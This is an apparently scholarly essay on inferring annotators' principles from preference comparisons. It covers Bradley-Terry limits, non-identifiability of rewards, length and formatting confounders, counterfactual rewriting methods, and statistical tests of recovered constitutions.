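Suppose annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the dataset, the formula fits best by giving a, b and c the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. If the same annotators never compare a with c, the formula fits the other two pairs perfectly, with a score gap of 1.39 in each. It then predicts that they would prefer a to c 94% of the time, but they would actually prefer a 20% of the time.

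To test the theory, the researchers generated two sets of artificial choices among 16 items. The first came from Bradley-Terry scores, and the second came from altered probabilities that no scores fit exactly but that are best approximated by the same scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the second. The learned scores came steadily closer to the best approximation in both cases, so most of the remaining error for the second set comes from the approximation itself. The total error for that set was still falling slowly at the largest sample.

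Written principles can together produce preferences that form a cycle. Suppose one principle ranks the answers a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. A majority of the principles then prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Anyone who extracts principles from a reward model's scores instead of from the choices can't find this cycle, because scores put the answers in a single order.

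### Values and mistakes

Findeis and colleagues cite evidence that annotators sometimes favour assertive answers over truthful ones. A constitution might express this as "prefer the more confident answer". At least four accounts of the annotator would produce the same choices:

| What the annotator values | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| True answers | Takes a confident tone as a sign of truth |
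| Confident answers | Recognises confidence and picks it |
| Neither | Picks the confident answer out of habit |
| Hesitant answers | Always picks the answer they value less |

A developer who believed the first account would train the model to be accurate, while one who believed the second would train it to sound confident. It is surprisingly hard to say what rules out the last two accounts, even though they seem absurd.

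Researchers first met a version of this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the agent behaves optimally and described every reward that would make its behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives their condition. If the agent always takes action a₁, then for every other action a,

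(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_a holds the chances of moving from one state to another after action a, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps taking a₁. The condition requires that no other action leads, on average, to a better position. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition because it makes all actions equally good.

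Ng and Russell called this abundance of solutions degeneracy. To pick one, they looked for a reward that makes the observed action much better than the next best, and they penalised large rewards so that most states would have zero reward. These conventions are reasonable, but the behaviour gives no reason to believe that the selected reward is the agent's. Ng and Russell also left suboptimal behaviour for later research.

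In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that behaviour has two hidden causes: a reward R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes every bias and error. If π is the person's policy, or complete pattern of behaviour, then p(R) = π. Observations can establish at most π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so their conclusion doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

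Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. For any reward R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Most people would object that such planners are silly, and the obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour, following Occam's razor.

Preferring simpler pairs doesn't rule out the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so it can't be much simpler than π. Three degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, because each takes only a few more lines of code once π is given. The first combines a reward of zero with a planner that always produces π. The second gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the largest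 immediate reward. The third negates both parts of the second, so the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and the planner takes the smallest immediate reward. Under this pair, the person always does what they like least.

The sign reversal also works on the correct pair, if there is one. A person who wants R and pursues it imperfectly behaves exactly like a person who wants −R but acts as if they wanted R, with the same mistakes. The second description adds only two minus signs. A preference for short programs might favour one description by a few bits, but which one depends on the programming language, not on what the person wants.

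The last premise is that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, and it is plausible. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures and even within one person, so a reasonable pair seems to need information that π doesn't contain. If the conjecture is false, favoring simpler pairs might eliminate some of the silliest ones, but the reversed pair would remain.

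Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Their poker example shows how readily people make these assumptions. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob bets as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe from his manner that he has the better cards. These opposite motives lead to the same call. They point out that even inferring her motives from what she does when she knows Bob's cards would rely on assumptions about how her wants relate to her actions.

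### Would modest assumptions about error suffice?

One could accept the argument and still doubt that it matters much in practice. People infer one another's wishes all the time and usually agree. Perhaps a modest assumption about human error is enough to recover the rules from the comparisons.

The most common assumption, used in the Bradley-Terry model, is that errors are random and become rarer as the difference between two options grows. This assumption excludes the planner that always picks the worse answer, and it fixes the scores up to a shift for each prompt. But it fails when errors are systematic. Suppose annotators value only truth, but pick a confident falsehood over a hesitant truth 70% of the time because they can't tell which is true. With enough data, a reward model will score the falsehood about 0.85 higher than the truth, and further data will only make this estimate more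 precise.

A better assumption would allow for the bias explicitly. Let T and C be the differences between two answers in truth and confidence, and suppose that

P(first answer chosen) = sigmoid(v_T · T + (v_C + b) · C),

where v_T and v_C measure how much the annotator values truth and confidence, and b is the extent to which confidence misleads them. The choices determine only the sum v_C + b. If the sum is 0.8, the annotator may care nothing for confidence and be badly misled by it, or value it at 0.8 and make no mistake.

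Suppose similar annotators now have an hour and a library for each pair, and assume that this removes the bias without changing what they value. If the weight on confidence falls to 0.1, then v_C is 0.1 and b was 0.7 in the hurried condition. So the reply is partly right, because a second set of comparisons and one plausible assumption can separate a particular mistake from a value. But the result depends on that assumption. The hour in the library may have made the annotators suspicious of confident writing, in which case 0.1 is too low an estimate of v_C, and the choices alone can't rule this out.

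Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice to infer an agent's preferences. They consider one early method promising. It starts by treating errors as random, then adapts to the agent's systematic mistakes. They also think that people can agree about one another's preferences only because they share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. The strongest case for relying on those assumptions requires them to be correct as well as shared, and nobody has shown that they are.

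### Rules with nearly equal accuracy

The rival accounts so far have fitted the choices equally well, but in practice rules more often disagree on some pairs and still have almost the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes his hypothetical example of two statisticians who fit different kinds of model to the same data. Both models may pass the usual checks but lead to different conclusions about what produced the data.

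A Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), these sets are large in practice, and the same feature can have opposite signs in two models with almost identical accuracy. For example, suppose longer answers nearly always contain more facts, so that length and facts, measured on a common scale, are almost equal. The scores "2 × length − facts" and "2 × facts − length" are then nearly the same, although the first rewards length and the second penalises it.

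Choices often determine the weights on a list of principles just as loosely. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed predictions of outcomes such as success in graduate school. Models that gave every predictor the same weight did about as well on new cases as models with fitted weights, as long as the researchers had chosen sensible predictors and knew whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome.

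In the earlier example, three principles had weights of 0.94, 0.41 and 0.41. If the principles score answers on the same scale and their scores are uncorrelated, the weighted total has a correlation of 0.92 with an equally weighted total. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.98. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the two totals would choose the same answer in about 93% of pairs, and most of the rest would be close calls. The data may therefore establish that three principles matter without establishing which matters most, which seriously limits any claim that annotators put, say, honesty before politeness.

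Small differences in accuracy take a lot of data to detect. Suppose two rules disagree on 10% of pairs and have accuracies of 65% and 64%. The better one is right in 55% of the disagreements. Distinguishing 55% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 400 disagreements, which means about 4,000 pairs. Clifford and colleagues' test sets had 128 or 400 pairs. If two rules are equally accurate, we can't rank them by accuracy however many pairs we test. But each rule is right in half of their disagreements, which suggests that neither describes the annotators completely.

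*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* argues that very simple models do about as well as complicated ones on most tables of noisy data. If that extends to preferences, a short, readable constitution can predict choices almost as well as the best available model, although there will be many such constitutions.

A researcher could keep several constitutions that fit the same choices. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, collected policies that take the same actions in the same states but rely on different features. Combinations of these policies performed better under changed conditions than single policies did. Similarly, a researcher could extract constitutions many times and trust principles that appear in every accurate one more than those that appear in only one.

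### What more comparisons can settle

| Source of the ambiguity | Effect of more comparisons of the same kind | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Few pairs separate the rules | Removes it | Pairs on which the rules disagree |
| Two features always occur together | None | New answers that have one feature without the other |
| Scores can shift with the prompt | None | A separate rating for each answer, if anyone needs to compare prompts |
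| Choices don't fit the scoring formula | None, beyond finding the best approximation | A model that can represent cycles |
| Mistakes look like values | None | Assumptions about error, tested under different conditions |
| Rules have nearly equal accuracy | Removes it slowly, unless accuracy is exactly equal | A larger sample of the pairs on which the rules disagree |

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, provided that each rules out some rewards that the other allows. They add that most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities, so another source isn't necessarily better. Annotators' written reasons are a promising addition, because praising an answer for its accuracy is some evidence that the annotator valued truth, even if a confident tone misled them about the answer.

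## Telling a principle from a correlate such as length or style

A principle can match the annotators' choices without having influenced any of them. "Prefer the longer answer" is the most familiar principle that might do this, because longer answers win more often than not in many preference datasets. They could win for at least four reasons.

Annotators may prefer longer answers because they want length itself, as a parent might when asking for a bedtime story that lasts until the child falls asleep. They may instead value something that tends to come with length, since an answer that covers every part of a request usually needs more words. The preference may also be a bias, as when an annotator skims two answers, picks one because its length is impressive, and would reject that choice on learning what caused it. Or the link may come from how the researchers sampled the answers. If they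 paired a strong model with a weak one, and the strong model happened to be wordier, longer answers would win even among annotators who never noticed length.

The table shows what would happen in each case if someone padded an answer or if the researchers collected the answers differently.

| Why longer answers win | Effect of adding words without content | Effect of sampling the answers differently |
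|---|---|---|
| Annotators want length | The answer wins more often | Longer answers still win |
| Length is a sign of completeness | None, unless annotators judge completeness by length | Longer answers still win while they are more complete |
| Length biases the annotators | The answer wins more often | Longer answers still win |
| The stronger model is wordier | None | The advantage may disappear |

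Valuing length and being biased towards it have the same effects in both columns, so the choices alone can't distinguish them. Nor can the choices distinguish other values from mistakes. The other cases are easier to tell apart, at least in principle.

### When the longer answer also cites a source

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers, and exactly one answer in each pair cites a source. The answer with the source is the longer one in 800 pairs and the shorter one in the other 200. The annotators pick it 75% of the time, whether it is longer or shorter.

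| Rule | Longer answer cites the source (800 pairs) | Shorter answer cites the source (200 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the answer that cites a source | 600 correct (75%) | 150 correct (75%) | 75% |
| Prefer the longer answer | 600 correct (75%) | 50 correct (25%) | 65% |

Length does not affect these choices, yet the length rule is 65% accurate and applies to every pair. It would easily pass the filter in inverse constitutional AI. It would also pass a test on held-out judgments, because another 1,000 pairs from the same source would contain the same mixture.

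The 200 pairs in which the rules disagree show whether annotators care about length. A second group of annotators cares only about length and picks the longer answer 65% of the time. The length rule is 65% accurate overall for this group, the same as for the first group, which ignores length. But in those 200 pairs, it is 65% accurate for the second group and only 25% accurate for the first.

The citation is a confounder. It affects the choice and tends to accompany length, so its effect looks like an effect of length. This example is unusually easy because the researcher knows what the confounder is and has 200 pairs that separate it from length.

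### Length, lists and assertiveness in real datasets

Researchers have known for some time that length correlates with preference, as Singhal and colleagues documented in *A Long Way to Go* (2024). In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported that annotators sometimes favour assertive answers over truthful ones. Such studies usually start from a suspected bias, and many rely on specially collected data or on properties that a program can count.

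Findeis and colleagues used inverse constitutional AI to look for biases in existing datasets. They generated and tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They then hand-picked the ones that looked like undesirable biases and had GPT-4o-mini vote on them for about 13,000 pairs. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy first and coverage in brackets.

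| Select the response that... | PRISM (7,490 pairs) | Chatbot Arena (5,115 pairs) | AlpacaEval (648 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| is more concise and structured | 42.7% (94.6%) | 42.9% (95.5%) | 47.4% (98.6%) |
| contains redundant information | 35.1% (3.0%) | 39.7% (12.8%) | 44.7% (7.3%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
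| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 49.1% (31.2%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |
| avoids acknowledging complexity of the issue | 36.9% (25.8%) | 37.9% (10.2%) | 28.1% (4.9%) |
| is overly general and vague | 26.1% (23.1%) | 26.8% (9.6%) | 30.4% (15.7%) |

The first principle's coverage implies that 97% of the pairs on Chatbot Arena contain an overly lengthy answer, which is hard to believe. GPT-4o-mini probably voted for whichever answer was longer. The second principle supports this reading, because its accuracy is almost exactly 100% minus that of the first on all three datasets. The model seems to have voted for the shorter answer and ignored the word "structured", so both rows probably measure length.

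Read this way, the results show a modest but clear preference for longer answers on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, where chance can't explain 57% accuracy on thousands of pairs. The preference appears in PRISM even though its organisers had instructed the models to keep their answers short. On AlpacaEval, accuracy was 52.2% on about 520 pairs, which is within two standard errors of 50%, although earlier research had found a preference for length in that dataset too.

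The third row shows that when the model found redundant information in one answer, that answer lost about 60% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 65% on PRISM. Vague answers lost even more often. This suggests that the annotators didn't simply enjoy reading more words, and it fits the idea that they chose longer answers for the extra content. It isn't proof, because redundant answers may have other faults, and the PRISM figure is based on only about 225 pairs.

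The preference for numbered lists is stronger than the preference for length, though lists appear in fewer pairs. These votes don't control for length, and the answer with a list may simply be the longer one. But Movva and colleagues controlled for length on Chatbot Arena and still found that Markdown formatting raised an answer's chance of winning, so length can't fully explain the preference for formatting there.

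The evidence on assertiveness comes mainly from Chatbot Arena, where answers that take a definitive stance without nuance win 57% of about 580 pairs. The same trait makes no difference on PRISM and appears in too few AlpacaEval pairs to judge. But answers that avoid acknowledging the complexity of an issue lose 62% of the time on Chatbot Arena, and a general preference for certainty would not produce both results. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the voters may have been reacting against language models' tendency to hedge. If so, a firm stance is partly a sign that the response answers the question at all. Movva and colleagues found that cautious, noncommittal framing lowers the win rate by 21 points on the same platform.

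Findeis and colleagues chose these principles to illustrate known and suspected biases, so the table doesn't show what mattered most to annotators or rule out other biases. The researchers argue that an undesirable rule deserves attention even if no annotator followed it. A reward model trained only on the annotators' choices may learn the same rule.

### Why sustainability lowers the win rate

The 34-point penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment looks like an accident of sampling. When organisers ask a model for diverse values, as they did here, it tends to include an environmental answer whether or not the question concerns the environment. In another pair that Movva and colleagues print, a beginner asks for help building a website, and an answer that starts with the site's purpose and audience beats one that starts with the environmental impact of web hosting. In a dataset about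 cutting household waste, sustainable answers would more often be relevant, and the same annotators might favour them.

Other features of the dataset support this explanation. Answers that make concrete, practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or systemic critique gain 36 points. Answers that offer cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details lose 25 points. The annotators seem to have penalised digressions in general, including environmental ones.

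The researchers also put the dataset's ten strongest features into one regression, and all ten remained significant. Judging by their effect sizes, sustainability and direct, practical advice were both among the ten. So the penalty for sustainability doesn't come entirely from its overlap with that measure of directness, though a better measure of relevance might explain more of it.

The penalty also varies with the annotators' politics and country, which may mean that irrelevance isn't the only cause. But the penalty could still have begun with irrelevance, because someone who cares about the environment may forgive a digression about it. The researchers' estimates imply that roughly one annotator in ten favours answers that emphasise sustainability.

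The cause matters because a reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize any mention of the environment, even when a user asks how to heat a house with lower emissions. Movva and colleagues advise developers to look for such associations and sample answers that protect against them. Here, that would mean adding pairs in which the sustainable answer is the relevant one.

### Holding length constant

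The cheapest remedy is statistical. One adds length to the regression that predicts the choices, as Movva and colleagues do for every feature. In the example with the citations, let c be 1 if the first answer cites the source and −1 if the second does, and let ℓ be 1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if the second is. The model is

P(first answer chosen) = sigmoid(β_c · c + β_ℓ · ℓ).

In the 800 pairs where the longer answer cites the source, that answer wins 75% of the time, so β_c + β_ℓ = ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. In the other 200, the shorter answer cites the source and also wins 75% of the time, so β_c − β_ℓ is also about 1.10. The only solution is β_c = 1.10 and β_ℓ = 0, so the regression correctly assigns no weight to length.

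The regression can do this only because someone recorded which answer cites a source. If length were the only variable, β_ℓ would be 0.62, and a researcher who had never thought of citations would see a solid preference for length and have no reason to doubt it.

Recording the confounder badly is almost as harmful. Detecting a citation is easy, but a judge model may be wrong in a fifth of the pairs about a property such as accuracy or respect for tradition. If the citation records had that error rate, they would list 680 pairs in which the longer answer cites the source, 40 of them mistakes, and 320 in which the shorter one does, 160 of them mistakes. The longer answer wins 72% of the first set and 50% of the second, so the regression gives citations and length the same coefficient, 0.47, even though citations drove every choice.

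Another way to hold a property constant is to compare only pairs that match on it. Movva and colleagues used both approaches to check a finding on Chatbot Arena, where answers that avoid sexual roleplay or descriptions lose 14 points. Such answers are often refusals, which voters dislike, so the loss might have had nothing to do with the sexual content. The effect persisted when they added refusal to the regression and when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, about 9% of the dataset. Refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

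Matching pairs on length avoids assumptions about the shape of the relationship between length and preference, but it uses fewer pairs, and those that remain may be atypical. If a complete answer and an incomplete one are the same length, either the complete answer is unusually terse or the incomplete one is padded. Annotators' choices between them may not generalize well to the ordinary case, in which the complete answer is longer. Matching on length also does not control for other differences between the answers.

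### What happens to completeness

Leaderboards also use the statistical remedy. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, adjusts a ranking in which a judge model compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. It fits a regression that includes the difference in length, then reports the win rate predicted when that difference is zero. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, presents style control for Chatbot Arena. This method adds length and counts of formatting such as headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry regression, which is supposed to leave scores that reflect substance.

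The adjustment makes sense if extra length is padding, but it goes wrong when the extra words add content that annotators value. Suppose one model answers both halves of a two-part question in 200 words, and another answers only the first half in 100. Annotators prefer the complete answer 75% of the time, which corresponds to 1.10 on the regression's scale. Suppose also that across the leaderboard, 100 extra words go with an increase of 0.8 on that scale, entirely because longer answers tend to cover more. Setting the length difference to zero subtracts the 0.8 and leaves 0.30, a win rate of 57%. The first model loses most of its lead, even though no annotator cared about length.

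The regression treats length as a rival explanation, although here length is a consequence of completeness. Adding a separate measure of completeness would restore the credit for completeness, but only if the measure were accurate, for the reason the faulty citation records illustrate. Without it, the adjusted win rate describes a hypothetical comparison in which the first model answers both halves of the question in 100 words, or the second spends 200 words on one half.

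Controlling for length can produce strange-looking results, as it does for the features that Movva and colleagues found on Reddit. With length held constant, they estimate that long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes gain 29 points, while detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations lose 10. These descriptions are rough and may miss differences between the underlying features, but it is also hard to say what a preference for long explanations means when both answers are the same length. Movva and colleagues treat the control as optional, and without it, features that resemble length appear among the expressed preferences.

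When recovering a constitution, it is safer to report how well each principle predicts choices both with and without a control for length. A principle such as "cover every part of the request" that predicts well without the control but poorly with it may only reflect a preference for length, or it may equally describe a real preference that takes more words to satisfy. Finding out which would require changing an answer's length while keeping everything else the same.

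### Rewriting an answer to change one property

Experiments can do what regression only imitates. Take an answer, change one property, and see whether the verdict changes. In the language of causal inference, if Y(1) is a version of the answer with the property and Y(0) is an otherwise identical version without it, the average effect of the property on a reward model's score R for prompt X is

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

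*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) takes a causal perspective on preference learning as a whole. In practice, a dataset contains only one of the two versions of each answer. A language model can write the other, but it rarely changes only one feature.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrate the problem with film reviews. They added typing errors to reviews that begin with a vowel, then asked whether the initial vowel affects a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. One error-filled review that began with "It" scored −7.6. They told GPT-4o to make it begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, as it nearly always does, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that the initial vowel had lowered the score by two points.

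Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changes the corrected review back so that it begins with "It" again, and this third version also scores −5.6. The method then ignores the original and compares the two rewrites:

effect = R(second rewrite, property restored) − R(first rewrite, property removed) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Both versions have correct spelling, so the correction cancels out. As the researchers added more errors to the reviews that began with vowels, the estimates from a single rewrite and from a plain comparison of average scores moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

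They also tested the effect of length on a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, where length should matter very little. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The estimated effect of length then grew under the plain comparison but not under double rewriting.

The method provably works under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o is, for example, as likely to fix spelling when it adds the property as when it removes it. Second, these changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the property.

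Length makes the first assumption harder to defend. A model has to remove content to shorten an answer and add content to lengthen it. The difference in content doesn't cancel out, because the longer version has more of it. One could reply that the content is part of what "longer" means. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction defines the property. "More helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" lead to different rewrites and therefore different effects. They also acknowledge that the quality of the rewrites is ultimately a matter of judgement.

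When they applied the method to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than the plain comparison suggested. They conclude that the models' supposed length bias may be mainly an artefact of how people had measured it. Any extra content in the longer versions should have increased the estimate, which makes the small effect more convincing. Developers had designed one of the reward models to correct biases in another, including a length bias. Its length bias seemed to have improved less than the plain comparison implied, and it may also have begun to penalise complexity.

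### Putting rewritten pairs in front of people

Those results concern reward models, which can score thousands of rewrites cheaply. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. To learn what influences annotators, researchers have to show the rewritten pairs to people, and the annotators of an existing dataset are usually no longer available.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, recruited new annotators. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 pairs of answers for each. Following the procedure of Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o answered a question and then rewrote its answer twice to produce one version with more of the property and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

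On average, these five properties had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with reward models' choices. Across all tests, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. So a reward model is a poor stand-in for people in this kind of experiment, even though developers train it to predict preferences. Language models acting as judges picked the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

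Comparing the rewritten pairs with ordinary data is more useful for recovering principles. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. If annotators preferred these properties for themselves, the preferences should persist in the rewritten pairs, where little else differs. The preference for structure did persist, and the correlation between structure and people's choices was substantially higher than in the training data. The correlation for jargon was lower.

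The simplest explanation is that people like lists themselves, whereas technical terms mostly accompany something else they want, such as expertise. But the two sets of pairs also came from different questions and annotators. The researchers add that a property may be more noticeable when it is the main difference between two answers. If so, rewritten pairs would exaggerate how much people care about it in ordinary use.

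For length, the correlation was about the same in both sets, but it is less clear what the rewrites changed. In the researchers' example, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also mentions jogging, cycling and the stress hormone cortisol, recommends at least 30 minutes a day, and is written in heavier prose. Someone may prefer it for the added facts or reject it for the style, so neither choice isolates the effect of length.

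Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewriting to reduce these biases. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given property and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. The property appears on the losing side of the new pairs, which counters its old correlation with winning. The models' average rate of conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon and a small one for length. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

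For structure, however, the rate of conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. Before the extra training, the models favoured structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. The extra training treated all five properties as faults. Where people chose lists because they liked them, teaching the models to avoid lists made the models worse at predicting people's choices.

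## Testing recovered principles on held-out judgments

Researchers who can't show rewritten answers to people can still test a constitution on recorded comparisons. They set some comparisons aside, extract principles from the rest, and count how often a judge model or other executor, given the constitution, predicts the held-out choices. A constitution will fail this test if its principles fit only details of the training pairs, such as black tuxedos.

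A constitution that predicts held-out judgments well has captured a pattern that recurs in the data, though perhaps not what the annotators cared about. The held-out pairs usually come from the same annotators, prompts and language models as the training pairs, so a rule that only correlates with what the annotators cared about will predict the held-out judgments if it predicts the training ones, as the length rule would in the example with citations.

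### The AlpacaEval experiment

Findeis and colleagues ran such a test on AlpacaEval, with 65 pairs for training and another 65 for testing. GPT-4o extracted the constitutions, and both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo applied them to the test pairs. The researchers ran the experiment with the annotators' majority choices and again with every choice reversed. The table gives average accuracy on the test pairs over six runs, except for the reward model, which they ran once.

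| Predictor | Original choices | Reversed choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no constitution | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o, recovered constitution | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o, principles written without seeing any choices | 69.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o, no constitution, verdicts reversed | 28.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no constitution | 64.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, recovered constitution | 67.4% | 39.5% |
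| Small reward model | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| Small reward model, tuned on the training pairs | 69.2% | 38.5% |

On the original choices, the constitution lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by four points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o relied more on the short list of principles and less on its own, more nuanced understanding of what people like.

The third row shows a baseline adapted from a technique called PopAlign. GPT-4o considers what would make a good or bad response to each pair and then picks one, without seeing any annotator's choice. This baseline did as well as the recovered constitution, so the 68.5% is no evidence that the algorithm learned anything from its 65 training pairs.

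A judge that already shares the annotators' preferences can score well with almost any constitution, because it can rely on those preferences wherever the principles are vague. When the choices are reversed, GPT-4o's own preferences give the wrong answer in almost three-quarters of the pairs, and principles written without access to the choices don't help. GPT-4o still scores 66.4% with the recovered constitution, so the constitution must contain information from the training pairs.

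The jump from 27% to 66% overstates the constitution's contribution. The prompt instructs the judge to choose at random if the principles don't apply, and a judge that did this for every pair would score 50%. That instruction could therefore account for more than half of the jump. The 16 points above chance are a better measure of the constitution's contribution.

The results also don't show that each principle is right. Reversing all the default judge's verdicts scores 72.3%, higher than using the constitution. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to a model's preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", in which the model picks the worse answer even where no principle applies. If that happened here, the constitution conveyed little more than "pick the worse answer". Real annotators rarely prefer worse answers this consistently, and the researchers expect most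 applications to fall between the original and the reversed data.

They repeated the reversed test on all 648 pairs, with 324 for training and 324 for testing. GPT-4o scored 61.5% with a constitution and 33.8% without one. The results were much more consistent with more data, as the six runs ranged from 59.9% to 63.0%, compared with 53.8% to 72.3% for the six small runs. The average was lower than in the small runs, which may partly reflect the pairs themselves. GPT-4o's default choices matched people's on about 66% of the larger test set, compared with 73% of the smaller one, so the reversed choices were also less predictable.

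To test transfer between model families, Findeis and colleagues gave two Claude models the constitution that had done best on the reversed training pairs. On the test pairs, GPT-4o scored 70.0% with this constitution. Claude 3 Opus scored 58.8% with it and 24.2% without a constitution, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 59.7% and 36.9%. The constitution clearly changed the Claude models' verdicts, but scores just under 60% on so few pairs are hard to tell from guessing.

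### How precisely 65 pairs can measure accuracy

The usual 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The 66% accuracy on 65 pairs has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 54% to 78%. The margin for the 61% accuracy on 324 pairs is about 5 points. Both intervals exclude 50%, which supports the claim that the constitutions do better than guessing on reversed choices.

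Averaging over six runs would narrow the first interval if each run used different test pairs. The paper describes a fresh random split for each run, but its results suggest that all six shared one test set. On the original choices, GPT-4o without a constitution got between 46 and 48 of the 65 pairs right in every run. With a new sample each time, its score would typically have varied by three or four pairs in either direction. The paper also reports a single figure for the untuned reward model, explaining that the model's scores are deterministic, but its accuracy could still change if the test pairs did. The six runs therefore seem to capture the variation between constitutions and between a judge's repeated answers, but not the variation from sampling the 65 test pairs, so the margin of 12 points still applies to the average.

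Small differences in the table therefore mean very little. The constitution lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the original choices by four points, a difference of fewer than three pairs.

When two judges see the same pairs, it is best to compare them only on the pairs that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose the judge without a constitution is right on 8 of 13 such pairs. If the two judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. In a test ten times as large, the same four-point difference would produce a split of 80 to 50. Equally good judges would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time, so the difference would be worth explaining.

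### Principles that look good by luck

Sampling error is a bigger problem when an algorithm tests many principles and keeps the best. Suppose it tests 400 worthless principles on 50 pairs each, and their predictions are no better than coin flips. Each principle has about a 1.6% chance of matching the annotators on at least 33 pairs, or 66%, so about seven of the 400 will do so.

An algorithm that picks five of these seven principles will produce a constitution that looks more accurate than any of the five alone. If the five vote independently on the same 50 pairs, and each matches 66% of the choices, their majority will match about 78%. On new pairs, it will match 50%. The principles might also sound plausible, because a language model proposed each one as a sensible explanation of some annotator's choice.

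One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each principle. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false positive by the number of tests, so a 5% risk over 400 principles becomes 0.0125% for each. A principle that applies to 50 pairs would then need to match the human judgment on at least 39 of them, or 78%. Few genuine principles are that accurate, so the correction would discard most of them along with those that matched by chance.

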